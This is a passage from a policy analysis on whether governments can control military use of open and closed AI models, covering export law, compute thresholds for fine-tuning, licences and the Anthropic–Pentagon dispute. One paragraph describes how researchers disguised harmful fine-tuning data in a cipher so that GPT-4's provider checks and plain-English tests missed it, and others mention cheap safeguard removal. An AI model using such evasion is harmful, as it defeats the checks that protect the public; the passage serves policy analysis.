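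Earlier tests found a similar lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with an American model from February on cyber tasks and with one from December 2025 overall. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched it with American models from February 2026 and November 2025, depending on the type of cyber task. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

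When an American company withholds a model because of its hacking skills, it can expect someone else to publish a comparable one within about half a year. During its five-month lead, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This was worthwhile, but only for the vulnerabilities that someone then fixed.

### Why nobody knows who is using these models

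The committees began their inquiry in April 2026 and used three American companies as case studies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees present the companies as examples of a wider risk, not as lawbreakers.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

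Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so a government looking for this use in trade statistics or payment records would have missed it. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but doing so also removes another trace that an outsider might have noticed.

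Renaming makes the search even harder. A developer can download a model, fine-tune it, rename it and build it into a product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. The committees compare this with the Chinese network equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove, though engineers could at least find that equipment on a cell tower. DoorDash knew exactly where one Chinese model was in a larger system, and still thought replacing it could take six months.

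The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests miss. An army that builds on a foreign open-weight model would inherit any such behaviour, so it has a reason to prefer a domestic model if a good enough one exists.

All three companies cooperated with Congress. Investigators could ask them for documents and briefings, but still got only a partial count from DoorDash. Investigators would not get this help from a foreign defence contractor.

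### What governments can still control

The best opportunity for control comes before publication. Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary, but a government could require one and use the time to test the model. CAISI and AISI have shown that such testing is practical even when the developer is foreign. They assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published. They found that it outperformed GLM-5.2 at building exploits, but they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing it.

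After a model's weights are published, a government can still put pressure on the companies that host it. Most businesses rent the hardware to run large models. If a government told cloud companies and model-sharing sites to stop hosting a particular model, many customers would switch to another one, but anyone who already had the weights and the hardware to run them could keep using it.

Governments can also refuse to buy products that use certain models. One of the committees' 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Another would create an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models and other components inside a product. Suppliers have good reason to comply, because they could lose government contracts if they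 lied. But a supplier may unknowingly give a false list if it bought a renamed model from someone else. Procurement rules also protect only the buyer's own systems and don't restrict what another country's army builds.

Limits on computing power would affect a foreign army more directly, but would mostly restrict the scale of what it does. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each fit in the memory of four 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, half the number in a standard server. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips applies above about 760 H100s, or 95 such servers, so an army could run dozens of copies without reaching the threshold. It would need far more chips to run thousands of copies at once, for example to search all of an enemy's software for flaws, and chip controls could make that difficult.

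Computing costs very little for small jobs. Vonk describes a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

End-use rules also still apply after publication, since a ban on using AI for a certain purpose doesn't depend on how someone got the model. But publication makes violations much harder to detect.

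### Would it be legal to require a licence to publish?

US export law largely does not restrict published material. BIS, which enforces the Export Administration Regulations, has no jurisdiction over unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough, regardless of how dangerous the material is or who downloads it.

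BIS wrote this exclusion into its regulations and has made exceptions to it. It still has jurisdiction over some published encryption software. Since 2020 it has also kept control of files that tell a machine how to make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver, if someone posts them online in a ready-to-use format. Model weights are arguably more like the gun files than like a scientific paper, because a computer can use them directly and a person can't learn much by reading them. BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights, but a developer would probably challenge it under the First Amendment.

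The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software and treated posting code on the internet as an export. Officials let Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it but refused permission for a disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge sided with the government, reasoning that it was regulating what the code could do and not the ideas in it.

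Two appeals courts were more sympathetic to the programmers. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student. The panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had too few procedural protections. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed the government to regulate what code does under certain conditions.

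Neither decision settles whether weights are speech. People write source code and read it to learn how a program works, whereas nobody writes weights by hand, and a list of 320 billion numbers doesn't express an idea in any obvious way. The *Bernstein* panel itself said that much software surely isn't expressive. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, and a model produces text that people read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

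Including procedural protections in the licensing system seems sensible, because they would burden the government fairly little and make the system more likely to survive a lawsuit. Judging by the faults the *Bernstein* panel found, the system would need clear criteria for refusing a licence, a deadline for deciding, and prompt review by a court.

Those procedures might not be enough. Under *Junger*, the government must also show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model no better than one anyone can already download from China. The government would struggle to explain how stopping the company makes anyone safer. It would have a much better case against publishing a model several months ahead of every open one. A licensing system limited to such models would be easier to defend in court, and would cover the only releases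 that give a foreign army something new.

### The case for publishing

The committees that criticised Chinese open-weight models want more American ones. They found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), part of the inquiry examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If the US government restricted what American developers could publish, those companies would probably download more Chinese models, and Chinese developers would gain influence while foreign armies lost no capability.

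The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that this influence is dangerous even if Beijing never deliberately uses it, because widespread adoption of Chinese systems makes other countries depend on them and spreads their security flaws. It also recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are, which discourages complacency about the American lead.

Openness also protects users from a supplier or its government. A downloaded model would have kept working when Anthropic withdrew its hosted models in June 2026. Vonk makes the same argument for individuals, saying that nobody can take a downloaded model away, raise its price or quietly change it. But the protection is partial, because users still depend on the developer for newer versions. The committees report that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate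 agreements.

Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, which organisations can use to check source code, logs and vulnerability reports that they can't send to an outside company. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 will help people secure their systems. Their own work also shows how openness helps research, since they needed the model's weights to measure how cheaply someone could alter it.

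Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argues that the evidence doesn't yet justify the alarm over open models. On 6 October, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer. There are also signs that attackers have used other models. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

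Most of these arguments are about businesses and criminals. For an army, the benefits and risks of openness are largely the same thing. A country that can't train a leading model gets a military tool that no foreign supplier can switch off and its neighbours can't take away.

### Where policy stands

The US government currently encourages open weights more than it restricts them. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. It hasn't published the framework, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it covers only closed models. Tech Brew suggests this is because a review of safeguards would achieve little if users can remove them, and because the administration wants American companies to publish more models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said the administration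 is very interested in building up American open-source AI.

The first reason for exempting open models is weaker than it sounds. The framework is meant to evaluate what models can do, and this matters more for open models than closed ones because developers can't withdraw them after release. If testing became compulsory, the exemption would also let a developer avoid it by publishing a model's weights. The 2025 rule on closed weights had a similar flaw.

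Some closed developers have taken the opposite position. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model's launch by publicly warning about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills. Fasano and colleagues asked governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which would mean including open weights in government testing. For American models, Congress could remove the exemption. To test Chinese models, the US government would need the developer's cooperation or would have to wait for the release, and it could not prevent publication in either case.

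China's government could restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and the committees mention reports that it has considered doing so. State policy has favoured publication, with the State Council calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If China did restrict access, the models already published would stay in circulation, but the best new open models would have to come from elsewhere. If Amazon's Ergo is typical of the alternatives, the restriction would at first set armies that rely on open models back by about three months, the gap between Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. China's own army would presumably keep its access to the restricted models.

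## Can rules reach fine-tuning and other modifications?

An army that downloads an open model usually has to adapt it, so a government that can't stop the download could try to regulate the adaptation. Most rules on large models apply to the developer. Treating every altered copy as a new model would give a developer's duties to anyone who fine-tuned one for an afternoon, but exempting all altered copies would let a company avoid those duties by starting from someone else's model. Lawmakers have mostly decided which altered copies count as new models by the number of computing operations used to modify them.

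### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act recognises that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when they become responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the *provider* of the new version, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. By default, the Commission expects a change to have such an effect when it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

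The Commission chose a relative limit so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and fine-tuning doesn't usually change the number of parameters. A modifier therefore exceeds the limit by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is more than 5 trillion tokens.

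Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the normal limit is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. A modifier who couldn't estimate the original compute would face a limit of 3.3 × 10²², about 60 times lower.

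The duties for an ordinary model are light. The new provider has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of that data. A provider based outside the EU generally also needs a representative inside it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

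The rules are less clear when a modification uses little compute but has a large effect. Removing a model's safeguards could take far less than a third of the compute and still significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the European Commission's underlying test. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so a modifier below it might still become a provider. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission treats the figure as the test itself and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes clearer definitions of both terms but does not specify how large a change creates a new model.

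The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the rules on general-purpose models remain in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendments changed the provisions on cooperation and written agreements between companies in the supply chain. The Commission can revise the one-third figure without new legislation because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

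The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an AI Office FAQ that links the duties of anyone who modifies a model to operational control as well as the level of modification.

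These rules give the EU little control over military fine-tuning. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. A contractor that adapts an open model into a targeting system for an army falls outside the rules, however much compute it uses. The original developer still has duties if it also offers the model to civilians in the EU, but they don't include keeping the model out of weapons.

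### What California tried

SB 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used a fixed limit instead of a relative one. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set both compute limits.

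For a base model that took exactly 10²⁶ operations, California's limit and the EU's are almost the same, at 30% and a third of that total. The gap widens for larger base models, and for one that took 10²⁷ operations, the EU limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁶, eleven times California's.

Below the fine-tuning limit, the altered copy could still be a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. However, the definition's clause on fine-tuning includes copies that used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That amount buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. Read literally, the clause would not have covered almost any real fine-tuned copies, which was probably a drafting mistake. Many of those copies would have counted anyway under a separate clause on copies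 combined with other software.

The bill required the original developer to anticipate more. Before training began, the developer needed a written plan for testing the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, removing safeguards, and connecting the model to tools or other software. It also had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. This would have been hard to do for an open-weight model.

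SB 1047 would not have regulated an army's own fine-tuning. Only a "person" could be a developer, and the bill defined persons as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. A private defence contractor could have counted as a developer, but only if its project exceeded the bill's limits.

California's later law, SB 53, dropped the separate test for fine-tuning. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law adds the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training, and covers the model if the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, now uses nearly the same definition. Counting total compute stops a developer from avoiding the limit by splitting one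 large project into stages, but it is an awkward way to identify who is responsible. If a small company spends a few hours fine-tuning an open model that already exceeds the limit, the total will too, although someone else did almost all the training.

In 2026, New York lawmakers also removed a provision of the original RAISE Act that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing to produce them cost more than $5 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The EU counts the operations used to generate unpublished training data but not those used to train the teacher model. The withdrawn US rule on weights would sometimes have counted both. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a regulated one without being regulated itself.

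### How far fine-tuning is from the limits

Take a 70-billion-parameter model that a contractor fine-tunes on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. By the usual estimate, this takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about 30 hours, and sixteen could do it in less than two. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $60. The table compares this run with several legal limits, assuming that the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

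| Limit | Operations | Multiple of the contractor's run |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (total training) | 10²⁶ | 2.4 million |
| SB 1047, for fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 710,000 |
| EU, a third of the original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 |
| EU, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 800 |

The contractor could make its dataset a hundred times larger and still be below all of these limits. Removing safeguards also takes little compute. Anthropic's researchers spent $4,400 on GLM-5.3. If all of it had gone on H100s at the same price, it would have bought about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning.

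Some researchers have suggested lower limits for models built from existing ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers *model expansion*, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and then continues training it. The paper estimates that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation, so it proposes halving the limit for such models to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU. This is a reasonable way to catch a developer who builds a new frontier model with less computation. It does not affect the contractor, whose run uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the proposed EU limit.

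To catch the contractor, a government would have to set the limit at around 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A law firm that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own documents would use the same number of operations as the contractor and need the same paperwork. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues. If only one in ten had crossed the lower limit (an invented share), regulators would have had 20,000 models to review, not counting models that companies had fine-tuned privately. The Shanghai researchers' distillation project probably needed less than 10¹⁹ operations, so it would still have fallen below the limit.

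Regulators would also have to rely on most modifiers to report accurately what they had done. The EU lets companies choose how to estimate their compute, provided they think the estimate is accurate to within 30%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the existing regimes has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to detect developers who use fine-tuning to stay below a threshold. This gap is manageable when a regulator supervises a few large companies that expect audits, but no outsider would notice a two-hour run on sixteen chips.

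### What else could trigger a rule?

A government could regulate modifications by their purpose instead of their size. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that make such material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the ban applies to a provider if this is the system's intended purpose, or if the system foreseeably produces such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards.

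These rules don't need a compute threshold because the purpose they target is unlawful for everyone, which is usually not true of military purposes. The training data can also be ambiguous, since aerial photographs of vehicles could help an army find targets or a city count traffic. Infrared recordings of missile strikes would be much stronger evidence of a military purpose, but armies hold most of those and keep them secret. A purpose rule could work against a contractor whose records a court can demand, but it would be much harder to apply to a foreign army.

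Capability after modification is closer to what governments care about. A regulator could require tests of any altered model that might have gained a dangerous skill, however little computation the change took. But a serious test could easily cost more than a $60 fine-tuning run, and many small developers wouldn't know how to do one. Özcan and colleagues also note that standard evaluations often miss changes like those in research they cite, where well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The cost of testing would be easier to justify if the rule covered only altered versions of a few highly capable models.

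It is easier to check who is modifying a model. A government could require defence contractors to report every model they adapt, regardless of compute or data. It already knows who these companies are because it pays them, and it can withhold contracts from those that don't comply. This seems the most practical trigger for a country that wants to supervise its own weapons industry. The rule wouldn't cover contractors abroad, and it would cover an army's in-house programmers only if the government bound itself as well.

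All these rules could still fail to cover changes to the software around a model. Scaffolding such as Scout AI's can make a model far more useful to an army without changing its weights. SB 1047 counted adding tools as a modification, but the EU's one-third test measures only training. Ansari points out that letting a model think for longer wouldn't trigger a compute threshold either.

Civilian companies already rely on this distinction. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, describes the Swiss company Unique AI, which sells software agents to banks and insurers. Unique AI links prompts together and connects models to clients' documents and databases, but doesn't change the models' weights. After legal advice, it concluded that it wasn't modifying the models and that the duties stayed with their original providers.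 The EU can still regulate such products as AI systems, a separate category with its own rules for high-risk uses, but military systems are exempt from those rules too.

A rule on scaffolding could be narrow, requiring approval only before someone connects a general-purpose model to the release of a weapon. This is much rarer than fine-tuning and has few innocent explanations. But inspectors would need access to the weapon's software to check compliance, and the connection may take only a few lines of code.

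### Who should have the duty?

Williams and colleagues set out three options for policymakers: regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They wrote mainly about civilian harms in Britain and the EU.

Regulating downstream developers directly would put the duty on whoever creates the extra risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that this might mean requiring them to test modified models for dangerous abilities and report incidents. They are cautious about this approach because downstream developers are numerous and varied, and because compliance costs fall most heavily on small ones. A downstream developer may also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of a change. If governments regulate downstream developers, Williams and colleagues want the rules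 to apply only to those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Regulating the original developers is simpler, because there are few of them and they have more money and expertise. They could add safeguards or limit which modifications they allow. But they can't foresee everything their customers will do, and they might refuse harmless modifications to protect themselves. A regulator with power only over original developers might also be unable to intervene when a developer's safeguards fail.

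Guidance and liability law would burden developers least but might not reduce the risks enough. Liability is especially weak in military cases, because people harmed by a foreign army's weapon can rarely sue that army successfully.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They say governments should then monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate some of them directly. This order is sensible for civilian models that run on a provider's servers. For open-weight models, the main way an original developer can limit modification is not to publish the weights, so including modification risks in the developer's rules becomes a restriction on publishing. An army also has much more money and expertise than the small companies that Williams and colleagues want to protect from excessive regulation.

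### What fine-tuning services can check

A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can do much more. It can check who the customer is before accepting a job, scan the examples the customer uploads, and test the altered model before switching it on. It can also monitor how the customer uses the model and delete it if it finds a problem. The European Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, so in the EU the company itself may be legally responsible for the change.

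Scanning the data has to be largely automatic, because someone reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read the contractor's 75 million words. A determined customer can also disguise the data. In the 2024 experiment on GPT-4 that Williams and colleagues cite, the researchers first taught the model a cipher using harmless examples, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. The provider's checks could not detect the harmful content because it was in cipher, and the altered model still behaved normally when tested in plain English.

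The experiment is two years old, and providers may have better defences now. They could, for example, reject data they can't read, or test a model using the customer's own data format. But each new check also makes it more likely that honest customers will be rejected, since a filter can wrongly flag chemical formulas, genetic sequences and rare programming languages as unreadable.

Military customers may not need a cipher, because a filter for harmful content would not flag maintenance manuals, radio transcripts or aerial photographs. The customer's identity is therefore often better evidence of military use than the data. Identity checks can fail too, as the thousands of fraudulent accounts used to distil Claude showed. A customer who is turned away can also download an open model and do the same fine-tuning on rented chips for about $60, unless the job needs an ability that only closed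 models have.

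## Can export law, licences and contracts control end use?

A regulator is unlikely to notice a $60 fine-tuning run, so end-use controls are meant to work through the company that sold the chips, published the weights or supplied the model. Export law can punish a seller who ignores signs that a buyer works for a foreign army. A developer can attach a ban on military use to the weights it publishes, and the supplier of a closed model can write limits into its contract. These controls depend on how much the company can learn about the user and what it can do if it finds a prohibited use.

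### What an exporter has to know

Lawyers call the US end-use controls *catch-all controls* because they can apply to goods that normally need no licence. The military end-use rule requires a licence to send certain listed items to China and a few other countries if the exporter knows they are for the armed forces or for making or running military equipment. The military-intelligence rule covers fewer users, mainly the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of foreign armed forces, but it applies to every item under BIS's jurisdiction. The Commerce Department cited this rule in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

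The difference matters for closed weights, which lost their own entry on the control list in November 2026. An American company would still need a licence to send weights to a Chinese military-intelligence unit. It is much less clear that the military end-use rule covers weights sent to other military units, such as a Chinese tank brigade, although other rules, such as arms-export rules, might.

Under the regulations, *knowledge* includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. But if nothing about a customer looks suspicious, the exporter generally has no duty to investigate.

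On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) explained how the catch-all controls apply to training AI models. A company may need a licence to sell advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A cloud provider may need one to use chips it already owns for such work, and an American may need one to help with the training through any service or job. In each case, the requirement applies only if the company or person knows that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

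So the seller has to know both who the model is being trained for and what it will be used for. The customer's name is usually on the contract, but the purpose is much harder to verify, because a customer working for military intelligence can truthfully describe its project as a general-purpose model. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the policy puts cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for military intelligence, which may let BIS impute knowledge to them in some cases. A cautious provider might then turn away every Chinese customer, and the rule on military use would in effect restrict customers by nationality.

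BIS also published a list of warning signs. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) mentions customers who never bought advanced chips before October 2022, are evasive about their parent company, or have no obvious need for so much computing power. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, data centres that can supply more than 10 megawatts to such chips "merit additional scrutiny". At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, warns that failing to make these checks may increase a company's penalty.

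These are mostly signs of smuggling or of large training runs, so they would not help a provider notice a military contractor that rents sixteen chips for two hours. The catch-all controls on items also don't cover published weights, which are outside BIS's jurisdiction. The rule on Americans' services might still apply, since it restricts a person's work. An American engineer who helped Chinese military intelligence adapt an open model could need a licence even though the model was free to download.

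### How the agency finds out

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on shipping records, tips, voluntary disclosures by companies, and visits to foreign buyers to detect violations. Visits in China need the Chinese government's cooperation. When a company breaks the rules, the agency may take years to build a case.

The prosecution of Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, is a good test because software, like model weights, is easy to deliver and copy. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. According to the US Justice Department, the company had sold software to the Chinese army's National University of Defense Technology. In February 2015 BIS had added the university to its *Entity List* of foreign parties that Americans need a licence to supply. The sales continued under an alias, Central South CAD Center.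 In May 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

That email was unusually strong proof that Cadence knew who its customer was. Without it, the company could have argued that the alias had fooled it. Even with it, the guilty plea came ten years later, and the university had used the software for much of that time. A penalty of this size probably makes other American companies more careful, but it didn't affect the Chinese army.

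The Entity List partly solves the problem of proving knowledge, since a seller only has to check for a published name. BIS can also list foreign companies that have broken no US law. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that, under the May policy, companies that train models for military intelligence in embargoed countries risk being listed. Listing can cut a company off from American suppliers, but the company can keep working. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, saying it had helped China's military to modernise. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3.

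### Licence terms on open models

Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use, warfare and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used one for military work anyway. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions, and described it in a paper that June. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science.

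The researchers used only about 100,000 military dialogues. If each was 500 tokens long (an assumed figure), one pass through them would have taken about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 could do that in under three hours, at a rental cost of about $5.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have achieved much. Meta and Pineau were probably right about ChatBIT. It was a small chatbot, and there is no public evidence that the army ever used it in operations.

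But the same facts show how weak the licence was. Meta could withdraw the researchers' permission to use Llama, but it could not take back their copy. A lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have had almost no chance of succeeding. Reuters could report the project only because the researchers had published a paper about it, and a team that wanted to hide its work would not publish.

Within days of the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let US national-security agencies and companies such as Lockheed Martin use Llama. Until then, the licence's ban on military use had probably stopped more American companies than Chinese ones, because the American companies had lawyers who read the licence and faced courts that could enforce it.

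China's army also needs American models less now. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that it was named more than 150 times in procurement records for the army and its suppliers. That October Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on DeepSeek's models, and about a dozen army tenders that mentioned the company. Tenders and product launches are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the systems work in battle. They do suggest that the army sees no need to hide its use of DeepSeek.

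DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited all military use. A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such ban. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek would have had little prospect of enforcing a ban against China's army.

### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The supplier of a closed model has more leverage, because the customer needs its cooperation to get the model. Anthropic tried to use this leverage in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*.

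American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

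That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

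Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. His objection on weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove vital to national defence, but argued that current models weren't reliable enough to power them, and said that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. On surveillance, he objected to the law itself, which lets agencies buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this too.

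The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to suppliers becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

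A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that might object during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic had suggested officials could phone the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. But an "all lawful uses" term leaves the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, and the government's assurance that it had no plans for mass surveillance would not have bound its successors. Neither position was absurd, and the ordinary solution would have been for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

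Instead, on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal letter that followed was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) interprets it as applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their defence contracts.

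### What the courts decided

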